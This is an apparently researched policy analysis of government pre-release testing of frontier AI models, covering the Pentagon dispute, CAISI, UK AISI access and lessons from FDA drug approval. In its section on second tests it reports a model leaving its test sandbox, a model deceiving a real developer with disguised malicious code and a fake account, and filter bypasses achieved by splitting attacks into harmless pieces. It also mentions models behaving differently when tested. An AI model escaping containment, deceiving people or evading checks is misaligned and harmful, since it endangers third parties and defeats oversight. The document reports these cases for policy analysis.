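Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a government can do to a company that refuses its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. After talks broke down in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and says the government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon also made new deals with other leading AI companies.

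Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two decisions can both stand because they concern different laws, but they leave other developers unsure how far they can safely refuse a government's terms.

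The appeals court's reasoning could also affect developers that have no dispute with the Pentagon. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that runs its model as a service has a similar ability, and needs it to fix the flaws that testers find. A military customer can reasonably want assurance that its supplier won't change a system during an operation, but the government could get that assurance through a contract without treating the company as an adversary.

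This dispute changed the conditions under which Anthropic cooperated with testers, although it was not about pre-release testing. The June export controls then gave the company another reason to avoid conflict. After the controls ended, a US official told Axios that Anthropic had eventually understood it needed to be on the government's side to succeed (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Being on the government's side could simply mean cooperating on a technical problem, but it could also mean that a company now has to stay on good terms with the administration to sell its best models.

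No published evidence shows that officials have used pre-release review to make a developer drop its limits on military use or change a model's political answers. But a developer that gave in would have little reason to disclose it, and the review framework is secret. Pressure can also lead to capture, because an administration that punishes one company can reward a more cooperative competitor with quick approval.

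### Does review before release violate free speech?

American courts are particularly hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a restraint. The objection to reviewing AI models before release is that developers also express ideas, through the code they write and their choices about how a model should answer, so a government that can delay a model can also delay speech.

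The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program's source code. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favour in 1999, treating the code as speech and the licence as a prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide.

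A model's weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because people can't read them to learn an idea. A developer's choices about what a model says have a better claim to protection. The free speech objection therefore seems fairly weak against the benchmark in Executive Order 14409, which measures how well a model can hack, not its opinions. It would be much stronger against a review that judged political answers, such as China's.

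There is some evidence of this risk in the United States. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* (2025) cites a 2025 Wired report that staff at the AI Safety Institute were told to prioritize reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated. Measuring bias is legitimate research, but if the same officials could also delay a release, a developer might change its model's answers to please them.

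Making the review voluntary doesn't fully answer the objection. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that told book distributors which publications it found objectionable for young people. The distributors were legally free to ignore the commission, but it reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. A developer that postponed a launch because officials had hinted at export controls could make a similar argument, although it would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech.

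A government could reduce the problem with better procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide promptly, bear the burden of proof, and face quick review by a court. The June order limits the government's early access to 30 days, but it gives developers no way to appeal.

### What happened to CAISI's independence?

The administration has also put pressure on its own testers. In April 2026, CAISI appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House forced him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight reignites* (2026). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (Mitchell, 2026) instead describes a change of plan, and a correction withdrew its earlier statement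 that Burns would leave CAISI.

A government could reasonably keep a developer's former employee away from decisions about that developer, but Burns could have stepped aside from tests of Anthropic's models. Nor had the White House generally treated industry ties as disqualifying. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the first leaders of its AI policy in the second term, both came from technology investing. Some officials attributed the decision to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

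Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term. He took part in the talks to restore Anthropic's models in June and resigned in July, after three months in the job. Financial Express's *Who is Chris Fall?* (2026) reports that officials did not explain why he left. NIST director Arvind Raman became CAISI's acting director, and the center still had no permanent leader in November.

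In June, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the new executive order. The White House also had the centre take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some administration officials resented the intervention because they thought the order had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

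Despite the halt, some of the American government's findings about the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 became public later in the summer. If officials keep publishing the weaknesses of foreign models but not those of American ones, readers will get a distorted comparison. The administration may have a security reason for the difference, since a report on a model still under review could help attackers. But that reason becomes much weaker once the developer has fixed the problem or withdrawn the model. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

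CAISI has very little money for its task. AP puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had the same amount in 2024, before its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and before the most capable hacking models existed. A small budget makes CAISI more reliant on developers for computing power, technical help and information about their own products, so cutting it to limit government interference could increase the industry's influence.

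In November, two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry or the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, and putting this ahead of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

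Others argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. This is plausible, because distance from the White House hasn't given the centre much influence. A national security memo in June omitted it from a section on AI threats, and the Gold Eagle programme, which coordinates reports of software flaws, did not list it as a participant in July. Staff who brief the White House directly might persuade it to act on a serious finding.

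An informal arrangement gives CAISI's testers no protection if a finding is unwelcome. Access to the White House would do more for CAISI's credibility if the centre also had a director whom officials couldn't easily remove and the right to publish its results after a fixed delay. A report criticising an American company on good terms with the president would be the best evidence that the centre was still independent.

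## What happens when several governments want early access?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. It dropped the request in October, and UK AISI tested Anthropic's next Mythos model before its November release. UK AISI is the world's best-funded government testing institute, but it depends on American companies, and apparently on the American government, for access to the models.

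### The White House's request

UK AISI lost access before the public knew of any request, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time UK AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and cites British officials' fears of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. According to tbreak, Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only certain US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

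Politico offered a likely explanation on 24 September when it reported the White House's request, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

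A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government publicly played down the effect and said UK AISI still worked closely with both companies and with Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of Politico's article, describes the companies as having to choose between refusing a testing institute they had worked with for years and risking the White House's anger.

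It is less clear which models UK AISI did not get early access to. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. But neither company confirmed withholding them, so Mythos 5.1 is the only confirmed case.

The official described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model. Yet UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Both statements can be true if American testers had finished with Astra first.

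The security argument is stronger for Mythos 5.1, which only selected organisations could use, than for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models. Those three models were already on sale when Politico published its report, so a foreign government could have bought access. However, testers often get versions without safeguards, and a leaked version could do more damage than the public product.

The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and announced it the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked him whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology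 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Access did resume. UK AISI tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### How governments had shared the work

The request broke with more than two years of cooperation. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to develop tests together. That autumn their institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, dividing some of the work.

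At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to build a wider network of their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

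The network mainly works on testing methods. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same kinds of test on Meta's Llama 3.1 to learn how to make results from different institutes comparable. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages.

Llama's weights were already public, so nobody needed Meta's permission to take part. The same was true of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that UK AISI and CAISI tested in July 2026. The network can help its members agree on a good test, but each government still has to get unreleased models from their developers. Most members have much less influence over American companies than Britain does.

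### Is a second government's test worth having?

A second tester can find things that the first one missed, especially if it uses different methods. For example, when private companies attacked the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5.1, 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Trajectory Labs sent about as many requests but split each attack into pieces that looked harmless on their own. It reported 11 possible ways around the filters, and in four cases it produced a working exploit with help from a weaker model.

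Anthropic played this down in its system card because the weaker model had supplied the critical steps. That is a reasonable point about how serious the weakness was, but someone who read only the 10a Labs result would not have known that splitting up the attack could work.

Testers also learn little about one model by testing another. De Zoete told the committee that UK AISI could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". Those tests may be enough to track how quickly AI hacking improves, but they would not show how an untested model behaves. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 21% of more than 1,800 scenarios. The figure for Opus 5.5, from the same company and month, was 3.3%.

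There is less public evidence that one government has caught something another missed. The best possible example is UK AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026, which took place after American officials had tested GPT-5.6 and the safeguards on Fable 5. During the exercise, Mythos 5 sent a real software developer malicious code disguised as a bug fix and used a second fake account to vouch for it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments in June, so outsiders can't tell whether it had seen similar behaviour.

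The exercise also supports the White House's caution, because adding testers creates more places where something can go wrong. The developer refused the code and UK AISI found no resulting harm, but its staff learned of the problem only when security monitoring flagged the test system's use of Tor, an anonymising network.

The earlier example can help show when a second test is worthwhile. With a 5% chance of a serious flaw, a test that caught 60% of flaws and raised a false alarm for 10% of sound models was worth 1.75.

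A second test of the same quality helps only if the first one missed a flaw. The chance that it catches such a flaw is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.012. The chance that it raises a new false alarm is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0855. With the same losses as before (100 for a missed flaw, 2 for a delay and 1 for the test), its value is:

(0.012 × 100) − (0.0975 × 2) − 1 ≈ 0

So the second test only breaks even. A second test that repeats the first tester's methods and catches 20% of the flaws the first one missed is worth about −0.8, while one that covers different areas and catches 90% of them is worth about 0.6. Governments therefore gain most from a second test when it differs from the first.

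The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the flaw would cause a loss of 100 in the United States and another 100 in allied countries. The second test is then worth about 1.2 to all of these countries together, but still nothing to an American government that counts only losses at home. That government could reasonably see little point in waiting for a British test, even though Britain has good reason to want it.

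### Why it matters who goes first

Testing by several governments takes longer in total if they go one after another than if they test at the same time. Suppose a developer has a model ready 35 days before launch. If American agencies go first and use the full 30 days in the June order, UK AISI gets five days, similar to some of its short past testing windows. The European Union and Japan get no time at all. If they all start together, each gets 35 days, but the developer needs more staff to support them.

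A developer could also lengthen the whole period. Anthropic said it had done so for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, partly because its chief executive had called for a slower pace, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

Testing a model first also gives a government control over what other governments learn about it. If American agencies test a model alone and classify the results, British officials have to trust whatever summary they receive. They can't check how many attempts the testers made or whether the tests covered a risk that matters more in Britain.

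Private evidence raises the same problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. A House of Commons committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused because the removed passages could help its competitors. On 4 December the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked again, this time for a confidential copy. His letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), accepted the case against publication but said the committee needed the evidence to judge the risks to the country.

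### Which allies got the restricted models?

Allied governments also want their banks, utilities and software companies to have the strongest models for defence. Many foreign organisations got them at first, and by early June 2026 Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The June ban on access by foreign nationals interrupted the foreign organisations' use of the models.

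When the ban ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations first and said it was still working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes a CNBC report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary.

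| Model (2026) | Did UK AISI get early access? | Organisations outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Yes | Many, as Glasswing grew |
| Mythos 5, June | Yes | Lost access on 12 June; US organisations got it back first |
| Mythos 5.1, September | No | None at launch, some companies later |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Yes | Some companies |

Foreign access had partly recovered by November, but a company in an allied country that relies on Mythos for its defences now has to plan for losing access suddenly.

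The European Union's AI Office can legally demand access to a powerful model on the European market, a power Britain lacks. Mythos 5.1 was not on that market at launch, but it has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sold to the public. The AI Office could argue that selling Fable in Europe entitles it to examine the underlying model, with or without its filters.

A European demand for early access could conflict with American export controls. Under an American order like the one of 12 June, a developer would need an export licence to show the model to European officials, but refusing to show it could lead to a large European fine. The developer might avoid both problems by keeping the model out of Europe, which would leave European defenders without it.

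### Three ways to settle who tests

One position is that a government should control strategic technology that its own companies develop. The American official's reason for the September policy began with "they're American companies". This approach works only if the home government tests quickly and well and other countries have no good alternative. Neither condition is secure. CAISI has about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and within five months a downloadable Chinese model nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

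National control also encourages allies to reduce their dependence. In July, before UK AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, British MPs warned that Britain might not be able to rely on its allies for critical technology and could have its access cut off "at whim". Wired-Gov's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* summarises their call for a national strategy. Narayan has also argued that Britain should develop more of the technology itself. But this would take years, and British officials would still want to test American models as long as people in Britain used them.

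A second position is that allies should share early access. Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further at the United Nations in September, offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Burnham plans to make the issue the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency.

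Sharing among a few allies is more realistic, but they would need to agree on how to protect the model and what each government may do with it. An intelligence agency could use early access to find flaws in another country's software and keep them secret. The allies would also have to decide whom to include. South Korea is a close American ally, but one of its companies had already lost access to Mythos because American officials were suspicious of the company's ties to China.

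The arrangement's main weakness is that the United States can withdraw at any time, as it did in September. A written agreement with a minimum testing period and notice of any change would help, though a government could still break it.

The third position is mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's test instead of repeating it, as aviation regulators often do with aircraft certificates. This would save the most time, but it would require common methods, full reports and some way to check that the other institute is competent and independent. Governments currently have little to recognise, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI certifies that a model is safe. Britain also couldn't responsibly rely on American findings it isn't allowed to read.

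A partial version could work sooner. Each institute would lead the tests it does best, such as those on nuclear weapons for the Americans and simulated network attacks for the British, and give the other its full results. Each would then repeat a small sample of the other's tests. This would keep most of the benefit of a second check with much less duplication, but Washington would have to share findings about American models that it currently keeps to itself.

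## How does it compare with drug approval?

An American drug company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. AI developers in the United States have no such duty, and no public standard defines what proof would be enough. The FDA's access to a company's full data and its wide choice of regulatory remedies would be useful for AI. Requiring years of trials and approving a fixed product for a specific use would suit AI much less well.

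### How a drug reaches the market

Congress built the drug approval system in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* starts its history with a 1906 law that banned adulterated and misbranded drugs but required no proof before sale. Manufacturers have had to prove since 1938 that a drug is safe, and since 1962 that it works. The 1962 law followed deaths and birth defects from thalidomide, a tranquilizer marketed in Europe.

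A drug company begins with laboratory and animal studies, before the FDA gets involved. To test the drug on people, it must file an application with the animal results, manufacturing details and a study plan, and an ethics board must also approve the plan. The FDA has 30 days to review the application, and the company may start the trial unless the FDA objects. The FDA can delay or stop a trial with a "clinical hold", for example if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, but it rarely does.

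The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives these figures for the three phases of trials:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Finding a tolerable dose and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early evidence of benefit, more safety data | About 33% |
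| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, rarer or slower side effects | 25–30% |

By these figures, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 pass Phase 3 (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.30). Most drugs fail in the company's own trials, so the FDA never has to refuse them.

The company then submits a new drug application with reports on all its studies. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, reviewing a complete application takes 6 to 10 months, and each specialist on the team examines a different part. Reviewers often redo the company's analysis. In an example from an archived agency handbook, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a medical reviewer checks how well the drug works in a group of patients the company hadn't analysed separately. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld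 data, and the agency also inspects the factory.

The FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which means it won't approve the application as it stands. The company can answer the agency's questions, run more studies, give up or appeal. In difficult cases, the FDA may consult a committee of outside experts, which also hears from the public.

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If 3,000 people take a drug, a side effect that affects 1 user in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), but one that affects 1 in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance.

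The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval. Manufacturers must report harmful reactions, and doctors and patients can too. The agency can require new warnings, further studies or limits on distribution, and can shut down a factory that doesn't meet minimum standards. The FDA's *Step 5* adds that companies generally need approval before they change a drug's formula, strength or label.

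Congress expanded these powers in 2007. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* compared 560 drugs from before and after the change and found no overall difference in how soon the FDA first took a safety action, though some kinds of action came earlier, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. Giving an AI agency strong powers to act after a model's release would not guarantee that it used them quickly.

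### Who has to prove what?

The manufacturer has the burden of proof, so a drug with inconclusive evidence stays off the market. The law requires "substantial evidence", which the FDA long took to mean at least two well-controlled trials. The second trial was meant to show that the first result wasn't a fluke.

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that one trial, instead of two, would become the default for drug approval. The change was smaller than it sounds, because roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved over the previous five years had relied on a single study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals had most commonly rested on one supporting study since 2017. The two officials who announced the policy left that spring, and BioSpace's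 *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* reports that some of the agency's recommendations then changed again. The FDA's standard of proof is thus less fixed than people who treat the agency as a model may assume, but companies can at least find out what the standard is.

By contrast, the voluntary American arrangement for AI lets a developer release a model unless officials find a problem serious enough to justify intervening, so an inconclusive test doesn't stop the launch.

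Hatheway contrasts drug companies, which must run trials under an FDA framework, with AI companies that test in private. The contrast is fair, but drug companies still run their own trials and the FDA mainly checks the results, whereas UK AISI and CAISI run their own tests on AI models. A government that copied the FDA would therefore spend less time on its own tests and more on setting rules for developers' tests and auditing the results.

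| | American drug approval | American testing of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the product | Fixed formula; significant changes need approval | Developers change models and safeguards before and after release |
| Measures of harm and benefit | Health of patients with a named condition | A classified benchmark for hacking; no agreed measure of overall benefit |
| Evidence supplied | Reports on all studies, plus inspections | Whatever the developer agrees to share |
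| Length of review | 6 to 10 months, after years of trials | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Power to refuse | Yes | None under the June order, but officials have used export controls |
| Publication of reasons | The label describes the basis for approval | No published threshold or framework |
| Recall | The FDA can restrict a drug or withdraw approval, but patients may still have supplies | A developer can switch off a hosted model in hours, but nobody can recall downloaded weights |

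Executive Order 14409 gives the American government a 30-day window to examine a model that may soon reach millions of people. The FDA has one review that short, but the agency uses it only to decide whether a company may start testing a drug on people, usually fewer than 100 at first.

### Late approval and wrong approval

The FDA can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, warns that strict standards deprive patients of useful treatments now and lead to fewer new drugs later. It puts the cost of the approval process at more than $1.1 billion.

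The harm from delaying a drug is hard to measure, because nobody can list the patients who would have lived if it had arrived sooner. The victims of a bad drug are much easier to identify, and they can sue or testify before Congress. An agency that wants to avoid blame may therefore be too cautious.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that delaying a good drug by six months costs 500 lives, releasing a flawed one costs 5,000, and six more months of testing would certainly reveal the flaw. If p is the chance of a flaw, waiting saves lives on average when:

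p × 5,000 > (1 − p) × 500, so p > 1/11 ≈ 9%

If the agency gives deaths from delay only a tenth of their true weight because nobody sees them, it will wait whenever the chance of a flaw is above about 1% (50 / 5,050). So it will hold back drugs with a 1% to 9% chance of a flaw, even though patients would be better off if it approved them immediately.

Pressure to be quick can cause the opposite mistake. If the agency gives deaths from a flawed drug a tenth of their weight, it will approve drugs with up to a 50% chance of a flaw. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why an agency under a deadline might behave this way. A missed deadline is obvious at once, and Congress can cut the agency's funding, while the damage from a poor decision may take years to appear, if it ever does.

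It's hard to predict which mistake an AI agency would make more often. Officials might lean towards release, because a delayed developer can complain loudly while the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. But in June 2026, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 a day after hearing of a jailbreak. Officials who expect the public to blame them for a spectacular attack could be even more cautious than drug regulators.

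### What user fees and deadlines did to the FDA

Slow reviews were a serious problem at the FDA by the early 1990s. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge drug companies for reviews and hire more staff. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, now 6 months for priority drugs and 10 months for most others. It could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed that target.

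The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the median at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones, and reports that the share of new medicines approved first in the United States rose from 30% to about 70%. The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, credits the fees with the whole improvement.

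In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. But that 15% is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few of them could change the result considerably.

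Carpenter and three new co-authors published a larger study in 2012. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the approval rate among drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

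Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with other drugs. If 5% of other drugs received such a warning, about 15% of the drugs approved near a deadline would. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, though withdrawals are rare and this figure probably depends on very few drugs.

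Carpenter and colleagues suspected that rushed reviewers neglected the final work on labels and risk-management plans. But they accepted that deadlines might still do more good than harm if patients got useful drugs much sooner.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*, saying it contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and including additional factors, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also disputed the 2008 study, so both sides had already taken positions on the question.

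Difficult drugs may take longest to review and also be riskier, whatever the deadline, which is a problem for any such study. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and the company's experience, but they couldn't adjust for every doubt a reviewer had. The evidence that deadlines cause a rush of approvals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the rush harms patients.

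AI reviewers would face the same temptation if Congress or a president penalised them for being late. The FDA's proposed agreement with industry for 2028 to 2032 has a partial remedy. It would let the agency extend a deadline once while a company deals with problems found in an inspection, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). A similar rule for AI could give testers a short extension when they have found a specific danger and need time to confirm it.

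### Calls for an "FDA for AI"

By 2024 the idea was familiar enough for Carpenter and Carson Ezell to call a paper *An FDA for AI?* That August, *Certified Safe* argued for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation, under which a developer would need a public authority's permission to release a frontier model. It recommended several steps for governments to take before applying such a system.

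Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is the best-known recent supporter of an FDA-style approval system for AI. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that he called for one in October 2026. Hinton said on a podcast that companies should have to convince a regulator that an AI product is safe before releasing it, according to the Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026). He estimated that a drug company spends around a billion dollars convincing the FDA and thought AI should face at least that kind of requirement.

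A requirement that expensive would keep small companies out of any market it covered. This matters less for frontier models, which already cost enormous sums to train, than for the thousands of products other companies build with them.

Others think the United States now has something like drug approval without the useful parts. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June that the voluntary programme was really a preapproval system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. That was too pessimistic, since GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks of its limited launch. But his complaint about unknown requirements still applied after officials finished the framework, because they kept it secret.

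De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle. She distinguishes a process with published thresholds, time limits and clear outcomes from one that depends on officials' discretion and companies' relationships with them. She cites export controls as a precedent, because the government has published the encryption strength or computing performance that triggers a rule while keeping its assessment methods classified.

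The heads of the leading AI companies mostly want to borrow from the regulation of industries other than drugs. Hassabis of Google DeepMind would copy securities regulation and Amodei of Anthropic would copy aviation regulation, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Both plans could still lead to a power like the FDA's to keep products off the market. Hassabis wants testing to be voluntary at first and later required for entry to the American market, and Amodei wants an agency that can block unsafe models.

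### What would not work for AI

The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks in its proposed use. A frontier model has no single proposed use, since the same model may write a school essay, check a contract and look for flaws in a bank's software. The FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, but those devices have specific medical uses. An agency could test a general model for a few severe dangers, but it couldn't realistically weigh all the benefits against all the risks.

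A Phase 3 trial also reveals more about a drug's later risks than even an excellent pre-release test would reveal about a model's. A model may change its behaviour if it detects that it is being tested, while a drug's chemistry stays the same whether or not anyone is studying it. A jailbreak can also become more common because someone posts about it online, which doesn't happen with a drug's side effects.

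Testing AI models on the FDA's timetable would make many findings obsolete. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.5 for a six-month priority review in April 2026, it would have had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, ready before the review ended. Trials like those drugs go through before review would add years. A long delay might be worth it if a model could cause a catastrophe, but the case for it would then depend on that danger, not on how the FDA treats drugs.

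Requiring approval for every significant change could make AI less safe. If OpenAI had needed permission to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, attackers would have had longer to exploit them. A better rule would let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and tell the agency afterwards. It would require approval only for changes that add dangerous abilities or weaken protections.

Blocking a model also protects people less than blocking a drug. Few Americans will take a dangerous drug that the FDA keeps off the market, but criminals can still attack American companies with a foreign model if the government holds back an American one. Chinese developers have already released downloadable models with strong hacking abilities.

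### What would work

The FDA's access to evidence would transfer best to AI testing. A drug company can't choose which studies to show the agency, and inspectors check whether it withheld anything. An AI agency with similar powers could demand results from every checkpoint, records of failed safety tests and the passages developers remove from their public reports. This would help most with the shortage of testing time, because testers could check the developer's work and concentrate their own tests on the gaps.

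Drug trials also offer a good way to measure how much a model helps an attacker. Researchers could give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a harmless version of a dangerous task. The GAO's test of public chatbots lacked such a comparison.

Coordinated release already looks a little like the phases of a drug trial, since Anthropic expanded access to Mythos Preview in steps. Developers could make each stage more informative by deciding beforehand what they want to learn, what would make them stop, and what they will report before expanding access.

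Participants in a drug trial should be representative of the people who will use the drug, as the Congressional Research Service explains, but governments and developers choose trusted partners partly because they are unlikely to misuse a model. A successful early release to these partners could reveal accidents and faults, but it would provide little evidence of what criminals would do with the same model.

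Fees could pay for more testing staff, and AI companies would fund the body Hassabis has proposed. By law, drug companies' fees can't replace the FDA's public funding, which is a sensible protection against capture. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted by BioSpace, says a fee buys a timely review but "does not buy yes". An AI testing body would be more independent if it kept the fee regardless of what it decided or whether it met its deadline.

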